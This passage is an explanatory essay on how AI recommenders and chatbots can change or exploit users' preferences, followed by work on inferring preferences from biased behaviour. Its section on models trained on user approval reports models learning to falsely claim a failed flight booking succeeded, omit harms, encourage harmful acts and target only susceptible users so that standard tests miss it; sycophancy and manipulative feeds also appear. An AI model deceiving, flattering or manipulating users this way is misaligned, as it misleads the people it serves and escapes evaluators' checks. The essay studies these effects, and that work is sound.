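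A better test is whether she would accept how the change came about if she knew the details, and whether she can still go back. The olive eater passes easily, but a user may not if she learns that her feed was timed to show the most alarming headlines when she was tired. This test also has a limit, because thorough influence can change a person's attitude to being influenced. Cult members, for example, often approve of how the group recruited them. In such cases the person's own answer cannot settle the matter, so other people have to judge the method.

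### A feed that scores better by changing its user

Suppose a user at first values each news story at 1 and each piece of clickbait at 0. After a month of clickbait, she values news at 1 and clickbait at 3. A month of news does not change her preferences. The table shows the score of a typical item from each feed.

| | News feed | Clickbait feed | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her initial preferences | 1 | 0 | News |
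| By her preferences after a month of clickbait | 1 | 3 | Clickbait |

The ranking of the feeds reverses, although she likes news as much as before, so each feed is right according to one version of her preferences.

A company that rewards its system for how much she enjoys each item at the time will end up with clickbait. If we count one item a month for simplicity, the news feed earns 1 every month, while the clickbait feed earns 0 in the first month and 3 in every month after that. News is ahead after one month, but clickbait leads by 3 to 2 after two months and by 33 to 12 after a year. An algorithm that tries both feeds for long enough and keeps the one with the higher total will therefore change her preferences, even if nobody gave it that aim.

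These yearly totals, unlike the two rankings, assume that her enjoyment before and after the change can be measured on one scale. Her choices can't determine that scale. If her later values were 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 3, she would still prefer clickbait, but a year of it would total only 3.3, against 12 for news. In practice the company sets the scale when it decides to count clicks or minutes, but a user who scrolls three times as long isn't necessarily enjoying herself three times as much.

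The numbers also don't show that the change was bad. If the feed had offered opera instead of clickbait, and a month of it had raised her value for opera from 0 to 3, she might thank the company. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. When they kept the mathematics the same but changed the story, influence that had seemed objectionable could seem desirable.

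### Which preferences should count

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations, possible actions, rules for what happens next and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one cognitive state to another. If no policy is best according to the reward functions of all the cognitive states she could reach, they call the task normatively ambiguous.

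Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he would never want it to, but if it turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would always want it to. Scored by his preferences at the time, the first exposure gets -100 points and each later one gets +100, so the system's total is positive from the third exposure on.

Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how a person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. This covers good teaching as well as manipulation, so influence is not necessarily bad. They compare eight standards for what a system should maximise and find a fault in each. The third column of the table applies each standard to a year of either feed, assuming that having no feed is worth 0 and does not affect the user's preferences.

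| Standard | Whose preferences count | Feed it selects | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Clickbait | Rewards changing her so that later scores rise |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to the whole period | Clickbait | Ignores her earlier objections entirely |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | News | Can lock in old preferences, or make her later self miserable |
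| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | News | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter their course | News | Forbids good influence too, and may leave little for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, with no thought for later | News | Some influence pays off at once, and short-sighted systems are less capable |
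| Privileged reward | A set that someone has judged correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to make that judgement, and pursuing the set can still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Either | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Initial preferences are not a safe choice, even though five of these standards either choose news or could be made to. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. A system that kept to his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points per step by his new preferences. Initial preferences also fail if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants. If he later lost interest, the system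 would draw him back in.

ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person does at least as well under it as without the system. Among such policies, ParetoUD rejects any policy if another would be better for one version and no worse for the rest. It allows either feed in the example only because the user at first values clickbait at exactly 0, the same as having no feed. If she had valued it at −1, ParetoUD would have rejected the clickbait feed, since her initial self would have been better off without it.

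Shortening the period over which a company scores its system may be a simpler remedy, but the company can't choose a safe length without knowing how its users change. A shorter period could help in this example because clickbait raises the score only from the second month. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of tasks, in which one irreversible change leads from one reward function to another. If the best average score after the change exceeds the best average without it, as 3 exceeds 1 here, then a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will make the change. But they also describe a user who clicks on clickbait at once and then loses faith in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead serves her clickbait, while one that looks further ahead does not. They report that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods.

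Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems to the real-time standard, because users click according to what they want at that moment. They compare RLHF to the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The RLHF comparison seems weaker, because a rater who spends a minute on an answer has little time to acquire new preferences, and flattery is more likely to affect her opinion of the answer than what she wants from life.

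Small invented examples can prove that a standard can fail, but they can't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that the system knew each reward function and how it would change. This strengthens their conclusion, because real systems would have to learn both. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences are changing even though they have no theory of how to do it.

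### Whether to teach a system people's weaknesses

A system can also profit from people's weaknesses without changing what they want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video service that each day picks one of 1,000 videos and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video, such as genre and storyline, relate to her preferences. Five others, such as cliffhangers, relate to her irrationalities. The chance that she finishes a video is

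P(finishes) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Here Δ_R is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, and doing something else is worth 0. Tricks therefore affect whether she watches but not what watching is worth to her.

Suppose one video is close to her tastes but uses tricks that work poorly on her, with Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.8. She would finish it with probability exp(−0.85), or 43%, and watching would be worth 5 to her. Another suits her less but uses tricks that work well on her, with Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0.05. She would finish it with probability exp(−0.25), or 78%, and watching would be worth −10 to her. A service that picks the video she is most likely to finish would choose the second.

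In a simulation of 150 users, a service given both their preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish an average of about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 points a day. A service that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got them to finish 46% but left them better off by about 3 points a day. Gorman and Armstrong also tested services that started with only one kind of information, and the one given only irrationalities did more harm at first than the one given only preferences. They conclude that information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous for an AI system to have than information about their values, and that the system should learn values directly instead of learning biases and then inferring values from behaviour.

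Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The formula for the user's gain gives tricks no value, so a service with information only about tricks cannot benefit her. The model also assumes that someone has already separated the tricks from the other features, although a viewer may simply enjoy cliffhangers. The size of the loss also depends on the numbers chosen. If watching were worth 15 − 100Δ_R² instead of 10 − 100Δ_R², the fully informed service would recommend the same videos but leave its users better off by about 1.5 points a day.

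In the simulation, the service that began with information only about users' preferences learned which tricks worked by observing which videos users finished, and its recommendations became worse for them as it learned. Withholding information about users' weaknesses only delayed the harm, which came from rewarding the service for finished videos. A system with a better objective could use the same information to discount clicks that came from a trick, much as Chan and colleagues found that the right model of a bias can make preferences easier to infer. The simulation gives good reason to withhold this information from a system rewarded for getting people's attention, but little reason to withhold it from every system that tries to learn what people want.

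Users in this model keep the same preferences throughout, so only their actions change. Researchers have to study people to find out whether AI systems change anything besides people's actions.

### What a conversation with AI can change

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. After about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, debaters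 were still 4.1 points behind.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of a debater's. Without that limit, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with it, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. A reader who gets a 300-word reply within a second has little chance to check it, so some of these conversations may have worked through a weakness in judgement rather than rational persuasion, even though nobody designed them to.

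Agreement with a policy depends on both beliefs and preferences. Someone who comes to support a tax on sugary drinks may care about health and money as she did before, and have changed only her beliefs about what the tax would do. The experiment could not separate changes in belief from changes in preference, because it did not ask people what they would think of the policy if a particular claim turned out to be false.

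Another experiment measured actions. Participants talked to an AI system or a professional canvasser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21p. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either conversation. If the AI had made people more generous in general, some of the increase should have remained, though the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect.

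The AI's effect on attitudes to policies also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months. The remaining effect is still evidence that participants weren't only being polite to the experimenters. One conversation of about 14 minutes therefore seems to change what people say and do much more than what they lastingly want. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, which matters because daily feeds and chatbot companions reach people repeatedly. The 28-day study of AI companions found a modest shift in whom people wanted to talk to.

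### Models trained on approval

In persuasion experiments, researchers tell an AI system what to argue for. The feed example instead depends on a system drifting towards influence because influence is rewarded. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens by repeatedly training language models on approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on clicks of a thumbs-up button.

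In one setting, a simulated user wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give lower ratings when the model mentioned an error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which gave them a false belief. In another setting, users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences so that more of them went ahead. In a third, users already wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. This appealed to their existing preference without changing it.

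When only 2% of users in that third setting rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings but tried to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

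All of these users were language models that the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour in certain cases. The experiments therefore show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users giving such feedback would be enough to produce the effect.

For real users, the best-studied case is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to return to it, even though it could make their judgement worse. Companies therefore have a reason to keep such models, and training on user feedback can reinforce the sycophancy.

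Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree with users more often. The direction of change depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the reward model's score, calculated over the model's answers before this training. If *a* is the share of answers that agree, the covariance equals *a* × (1 − *a*) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of the others). Suppose half of the answers agree, and these score 1.2 on average while the others score 1.0. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is positive, so a little training makes agreement more common. If raters' bias produced the gap in scores, training amplifies that bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

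*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for the gap in three real training datasets of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the share of answers that echoed the user's opinion rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% in a later stage that rewarded correct answers.

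Given these results, raters' preferences are unlikely to be the main cause of sycophancy. Human feedback may still contribute, because developers often use other chatbots' answers as examples in earlier training, and raters' preferences may have shaped those chatbots. The results also provide little evidence about changed preferences, because the models that Yang and colleagues studied learned from fixed sets of comparisons and could not change a person and then collect a better rating from her. A system that trains continually on the same users could do this, and general tests for sycophancy could miss it, as they did in the simulations where 2% of users were susceptible.

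Evidence for the full sequence in the feed example, in which a system changes what people want and benefits from the change, is therefore mostly theoretical. Researchers have shown separately that AI can change beliefs and actions, that simulated approval can lead a model to manipulate, and that some tastes shift with exposure. Nobody has yet tracked real users' preferences while a system was being trained on their reactions and compared them with those of a group whose feed stayed the same.

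### Governing influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think designers cannot build systems that leave preferences alone, because any interface makes some actions easier than others, and even asking people what they want can affect the answer. They argue that designers should accept influence as normal and govern how a person's preferences develop over time. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values, all of which can change and conflict.

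They propose five limits on what a system may do while trying to make someone's life go well. It should not create lasting conflict between the layers, such as a craving for clickbait in someone who wants to be well informed. The person should be able to look back at the end and stand by the outcome. The system should not move her preferences too far from where a baseline policy would have left them, and it should not add to the factual mistakes they rest on. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

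In the feed example, looking back would not rule out clickbait, because a user who now values it at 3 may be content with it. Carroll and colleagues found the same fault in final preferences. The limit on distance would rule out clickbait if the baseline is a news feed. Clickbait then changes how much she values it by 3, and a designer could set the maximum change at 1.

That limit has a flaw, however. Kanwal and Tran cap both the distance at any one time and the sum of the distances over all time steps, so a lasting change keeps using up the total allowance after it has stopped growing. With a total allowance of 12, a user whose preferences stay 3 away from the baseline reaches the limit in four months. If the change were a love of opera that she is glad to have, the system would have to undo it to stay within the limit. Counting only new changes would fix this.

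The choice of baseline is a deeper problem, because it decides what counts as influence. Suppose the user would otherwise have spent the month on a rival app full of clickbait. Measured against that app, the clickbait feed has no influence on her, while the news feed moves her by 3. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits open, and say that the right baseline depends on context. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when, for instance, a person is already heading into addiction, and that intervention may then be needed to protect her agency. Someone would have to decide which changes are improvements, and whoever did so for a widely used system would help shape what millions of people come to want.

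Kanwal and Tran can answer that somebody already makes this choice. A company that optimizes its feed for minutes watched has picked a direction for its users' tastes, and stating the choice openly at least lets people argue about it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks present systems are neutral, but it doesn't show that a company or a government should be the one to choose. Deliberate steering could be worse than drift if the people in charge are mistaken or self-interested.

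Rules about methods would leave them less to decide. A ban on false claims, or on holding alarming headlines until users are tired, applies equally whether a feed promotes news, clickbait or opera. Such rules would not cover a feed that changes tastes slowly and honestly, as the parent does with olives. In that case the user should decide before the change begins whether she wants it, for the same reason that a patient's wishes before an operation should decide her treatment. A feed could ask whether she wants to try unfamiliar things, show her after a month how her reading has changed, and offer to restore the old selection. The company should also not count her new enthusiasm for clickbait as a success, since its own feed produced it.

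## Inferring preferences when the biases are modelled

Many errors affect what a person does without changing what she wants. The woman who orders pizza after a late train may want salad as much as ever, and a system that understood how tiredness affects her could give those orders less weight. Bayesian inverse planning makes this kind of correction. The system considers many possible people with different preferences, beliefs and biases, works out what each of them would do, and compares this with what the woman actually did. The calculation has three steps:

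1. The system starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases that it considers possible.
2. For each combination, it simulates a person like that and calculates how likely she is to make each choice.
3. When the real person chooses, the system multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability that such a person would have made that choice. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

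Ordinary IRL can follow the same steps, but it varies only the preferences and assumes everyone decides in the same near-rational way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) also lets the simulated people hold false beliefs and give in to temptation.

### Temptation on the way to dinner

They represented temptation with hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts this way divides the value of anything in the future by 1 + k × delay, where k measures how strongly she discounts. At k = 1, with delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 110 ÷ 2 = 55, so she takes the $100. If the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she would rather wait for the $110. But when the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Someone who discounted exponentially would never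 change her mind like this, because each extra day of delay would reduce the value by the same percentage.

Suppose a woman with k = 1 is walking to dinner. Donuts are worth +10 to her on arrival and −12 one step later, when she regrets them. A meal at the vegetarian café is worth +6. The donut shop is two steps away, and the café is one step beyond it.

| Where she is | Value of donuts | Value of the café |
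|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 ÷ 3 − 12 ÷ 4 = 0.33 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |
| One step from the donut shop | 10 ÷ 2 − 12 ÷ 3 = 1 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| At the shop door | 10 − 12 ÷ 2 = 4 | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 |

She prefers the café until she reaches the shop door, where donuts are worth 4 to her and the café is worth 3. If she is a naive planner, she assumes that she will weigh her options at the door as she does now, so she takes the short route and ends up eating donuts. If she is a sophisticated planner, she correctly predicts that she would give in, so she takes a five-step detour to the café, which is worth 6 ÷ 6 = 1.0 to her at the start. Walking past the shop to the café would be worth 1.5, but she knows she would stop for donuts, which are worth only 0.33 to her at the start.

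An observer that assumes each woman plans optimally, without discounting, will misread both. It will infer that the naive woman prefers donuts, although without discounting they are worth 10 − 12 = −2 to her and the café is worth 6. It will correctly infer that the sophisticated woman likes the café, but it can't explain why she walked five steps instead of three. If it attributes the longer route to carelessness, it will also treat her other choices as weaker evidence of her preferences. If it decides that she enjoys walking, it may start planning longer routes for her.

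An observer that allows for discounting can do better. Suppose it considers two possible preferences. Either she regrets donuts, as above, or she has no regrets, so the −12 becomes 0 and donuts are her favourite. It also considers three ways of planning, and gives each of the six combinations the same prior probability. It assumes she follows her best plan 90% of the time and otherwise ends up with one of the other outcomes at random.

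| Preference | Way of planning | With the detour open | With the detour closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets donuts | No discounting | Café, short route | Café |
| Regrets donuts | Naive | Donuts | Donuts |
| Regrets donuts | Sophisticated | Café, by the detour | Donuts |
| No regrets | Any of the three | Donuts | Donuts |

Now suppose she takes the detour on the one evening when it is open, and eats donuts on two evenings when it is closed. A sophisticated woman who regrets donuts would do this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, while a woman with no regrets would do it with probability 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405. After adding up all six combinations, the observer assigns a probability of 86% to her preferring the café, even though she ate donuts on two of the three evenings. An observer that considers only people who do not discount assigns this a probability of 1%.

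A single evening is much less informative. If the observer sees only that she ate donuts with the detour open, it assigns a 27% probability to her preferring the café, compared with 5% if it ignores discounting. It has reason to be unsure, because a naive woman who regrets eating donuts and a woman who loves them behave the same way.

### Comparing the model with human judgement

Evans and colleagues' model covers many more possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how strongly they discount, how often they make random errors, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. The paper's examples take place on a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain.

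In the first example, Alice heads for the café but turns off at the second donut branch. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to the first branch, which was closer to where she started. Her route is therefore inefficient whichever food she prefers. Under the model, either she makes a lot of random errors or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to make her walk past the donut shop.

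Beth avoids the second branch by taking a longer route to the café. This could be foresight, but if the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing that it was closed. The model allows for both explanations. If she was probably sure that the noodle shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence about whether she likes them.

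In the third example, one person eats donuts twice and takes Beth's route to the café once. The model gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. This is lower than the 86% in the smaller example because the model considers many more strengths of preference, discounting and error. The probability rises if the prior makes frequent random errors less likely. A model without discounting infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the trip to the café as a random error, so its predictions of what the person will do next are very uncertain.

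Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at judging others' preferences in simple, familiar settings, so they then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants had seen the walker choose the café on two earlier trips and knew the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety.

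In the second experiment, participants had neither of those clues and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. This time they cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. One participant, for example, suggested that the walker "did not know there was a closer location" for donuts. The model also favoured these explanations, because temptation explains the routes only if the values of the two foods fall within a narrow range.

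In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips in which the walker ate donuts twice, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. But that is a split of 27 to 23, which could easily have happened by chance. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but if each person answered once, that is only one standard error and the margin should be about 14 points. The result better supports the weaker claim that people don't simply assume others prefer what they choose most often. If they did, nearly all of them would have said donuts, and only about half did.

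The walkers were also invented, so they had no true preferences to infer. Agreement between the model and the participants shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but both could be making the same mistake. Evans and colleagues recognise this and call for other standards for testing such algorithms.

### Impatience or difficulty with the sums

Modelling impatience can greatly change an estimate of what a procrastinator values. In slides on their work, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper within eight days and never does it. The work takes her 1 unit of effort, and she values each day that her friend has the comments at R. An optimal planner would do the work if R × 6 was more than about 1, so an observer who assumes optimal planning infers that R is below about 0.17. The observer also has to assume that she makes a lot of random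 errors, because she would have had no reason to promise if R were that low.

A naive discounter with k = 1 could value helping three times as much and still do nothing. If R is 0.5, putting the work off until tomorrow makes the effort feel like 0.5 instead of 1, and loses one day's benefit, which feels like 0.25. So she decides to do it tomorrow, but then she faces the same comparison again. When the model includes discounting, the estimated value of helping is still low, but clearly higher than when discounting is left out.

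A wrong estimate of a person's preferences can lead a system to give harmful help. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models people as driven by two mental systems, similar to the common distinction between quick, automatic responses and slower deliberation. IRL that assumed a single rational actor could infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that left people worse off. An adapted algorithm inferred the goals correctly. In the restaurant example, a system that treated the naive woman's choice of donuts as her true preference might direct her to a donut shop closer to home.

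A model of impatience can also be wrong about why people choose as they do. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tests whether the hyperbolic pattern comes partly from the difficulty of evaluating delayed payments. Making the choices more complex strengthened the pattern, and it appeared almost unchanged in tasks that needed similar calculations but involved no delay. People who showed the pattern also tended to choose inconsistently and to be unsure of their answers.

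Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may not be especially eager for money today if her choice comes from difficulty calculating the value of each option. A model of impatience could predict her choice, but it would not show that the simplest remedy is to help her with the calculation. Difficulty with calculation matters less for temptation by food, because a hungry woman outside a donut shop has nothing difficult to calculate.

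### When a bias reveals more than rationality would

Biased choices can be more informative than rational ones if the observer knows the bias. Suppose the observer of the woman on her way to dinner knows that she regrets donuts and how she discounts, but not how much she values the café. If she did not discount, she would walk straight to the café for any value above −2, so the observer would learn very little from seeing her there. A sophisticated discounter behaves in one of three ways:

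- If the café is worth less than 2 to her, she eats donuts.
- If it is worth between 2 and 8, she takes the detour.
- If it is worth more than 8, she takes the short route, because she can trust herself to walk past the shop.

Her detour therefore shows that the café's value is between 2 and 8, a range her choices could not have revealed if she had been perfectly rational.

Chan and colleagues tested how general this is by changing the Bellman equation one part at a time. Rational planners use this equation to value a situation by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next. Heavier discounting produced short-sighted people, and distorted probabilities produced optimists, pessimists and people who overestimated their control over events. Other changes made people care more about losses than gains, or plan for the single best moment rather than the total reward.

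They simulated these people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the type and strength of the bias. After 30 observed steps, every type of bias except the one based on gains and losses was more informative than perfect rationality when set to its most helpful strength, and optimism was the most informative. However, many other strengths made inference worse, and real people's biases may not be at a helpful strength.

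The driving simulation had four possible reward functions, so an observer with no information would give the true one a probability of 25%. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer typically still gave the true one 25%, because drivers with different preferences all drove in much the same way. The typical probability rose to 44% for drivers who planned five steps ahead and 50% for those who planned three.

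Chan and colleagues also proved that in some tasks a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of the possible reward functions she has, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it exactly. In the choice between salad and pizza, a perfectly rational woman orders salad every night whether she prefers it by a reward of 1 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational woman orders it more often if the difference is 3, so an observer can infer the strength of her preference from how often she mistakenly orders pizza. The observer needs to know β to do this, because choosing more carefully would also make her order salad more often. The observer also needs a long record of her choices, because the proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how often she would choose each option.

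Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and finds that their preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to throw away some fish. If she always knows whether it has gone off, her choices show only that she avoids bad fish and eats good fish. If she throws it away when there is a 30% chance that it is bad, she must think that eating bad fish is at least 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as wasting good fish. If she eats it when the chance is 20%, she must think it is at most 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as bad. The result also covers people who do not decide optimally.

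Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot learns more, but they have not tried this with real people. Their main conclusion is that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational, so it is fortunate that irrational behaviour can be so informative.

### People who are still learning

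In all of these examples, the person's way of choosing stays the same while the observer watches. But someone who is new to a task or a cuisine changes her choices as she learns. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that this learning can also help an observer infer her preferences, if the observer accounts for it.

In their simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and another usually leads to a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. Suppose the swaps happen half the time, so each action is equally likely to produce either fruit. A person who knows this has no reason to favour one action, so we can't infer her tastes from her choices. But someone still learning what the actions do will probably repeat an action that gave her an apple if she prefers apples, and try the other one if she prefers bananas. If she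 repeats an action 73% of the time after getting her favourite fruit and 27% of the time after getting the other, then one repeat after an apple raises the probability that she prefers apples from 50% to 73%.

Giles and Chan also simulated learners on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a pure guess would give the true one a probability of 4%. Learners revealed more about their reward functions than experienced people did when both made many random errors, but less when both made few. An observer that wrongly treated learners as experienced gave the true function a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Knowing that the person was learning helped considerably, even if the observer was wrong about the details of how she learned. For one kind of learner, the probability given to the true function stayed at 20% or more across a wide range of wrong assumptions.

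When the observer wrongly treated a learner as experienced, her earliest demonstrations were the most misleading, and its inferences improved as her behaviour settled. A designer who can't model learning should therefore let people practise before the system starts recording, as many researchers already do.

These results come from simulations, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved the guarantees and limits described earlier. The table lists their proven results alongside the cases where they have only a conjecture.

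| What the observer wants to recover | Learner whose average shortfall shrinks to zero | Boltzmann learner whose estimates converge on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Her best option | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| How often she would choose each option under the Boltzmann formula | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| Her whole reward function | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

A simple example proves the impossibility. A diner who orders curry every night from the start is choosing perfectly if curry is the only dish she enjoys, but also if she enjoys every dish equally. The observer can never tell these two cases apart by watching more dinners, so any guess it makes will be wrong by a fixed amount every night in at least one of them.

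A Boltzmann learner orders her less favoured dishes often enough for an observer to estimate how much she likes them. The observer takes the logarithm of each dish's share of her orders, subtracts the average of these logarithms and divides by β. Suppose β = 1 and, once she has settled, she orders curry 60% of the time, noodles 30% and soup 10%. The estimated values are 0.83 for curry, 0.14 for noodles and −0.96 for soup, so curry's value is 1.79 higher than soup's.

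Her early experiments distort this estimate less over time. If she chose at random for her first 30 dinners, the observer would estimate the gap between curry and soup as about 1.12 after 100 dinners and 1.71 after 1,000.

The guarantee holds only once she has tried every dish, and it is weak for dishes she rarely orders. If soup made up 1% of her orders instead of 10%, the bound on the error would be about ten times looser. The observer also has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the Boltzmann model does not really capture limited thinking, because a person would need perfect estimates of her own rewards to follow it exactly.

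Even without the two conjectures, the proved result helps an observer find a good option. If the observer knows the value of every dish to within 0.1, the dish it ranks first can't be more than 0.2 worse than her real favourite. The precise bound that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture remains unproved.

### How people simplify a choice

Most of these models start with a rational planner and change one part of it. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) start instead with the shortcuts people use. They studied judgements about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that some people consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. Others simply count how many features favour each patient.

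Their model has two stages. Editing rules first simplify or transform each feature, for example by turning "four dependents" into "has dependents". A second rule then combines the edited features by counting them or applying a formula such as Bradley–Terry. The system learns the editing rules from each person's choices, because different people use different shortcuts.

Suppose patient A has four dependents and has waited three years, while patient B has one dependent and has waited five. Someone who asks only whether a patient has dependents treats the two as tied on dependents and chooses B for the longer wait. A standard linear model, which gives each additional dependent the same weight, might fit this choice by giving dependents very little weight. But if B had no dependents, she might readily choose A. No single weight per dependent describes her well, because only the first one matters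 to her.

Cousins and colleagues report that their models predicted choices at least as accurately as earlier models and were easier to interpret. But even a model that closely matches a person's reasoning can leave her preference unclear. She may ignore the number of dependents to save effort, or she may believe that a parent of one child deserves a kidney as much as a parent of four. The editing rule is the same in both cases, but she would want a system to take the number into account on her behalf only if she was ignoring it to save effort.

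Researchers still have to choose which biases or shortcuts a model can contain. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explored learning the biases from data instead in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), though Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited.

### Which errors suit this method

Inverse planning works best for errors that come between a stable preference and an action, and that lead to different behaviour in different circumstances. False beliefs are the clearest case. A woman who walks to a closed noodle shop because she thinks it is open will stop going when she learns the truth, while a woman who enjoys the walk will keep going. The system can test its explanation by telling her the shop is closed. The method also suits impatience, because a person who discounts hyperbolically will choose differently when both options are far away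 than when one is immediate. A meal planner could ask a user on Sunday what she wants for dinner on Friday, and compare her answer with what she orders that day.

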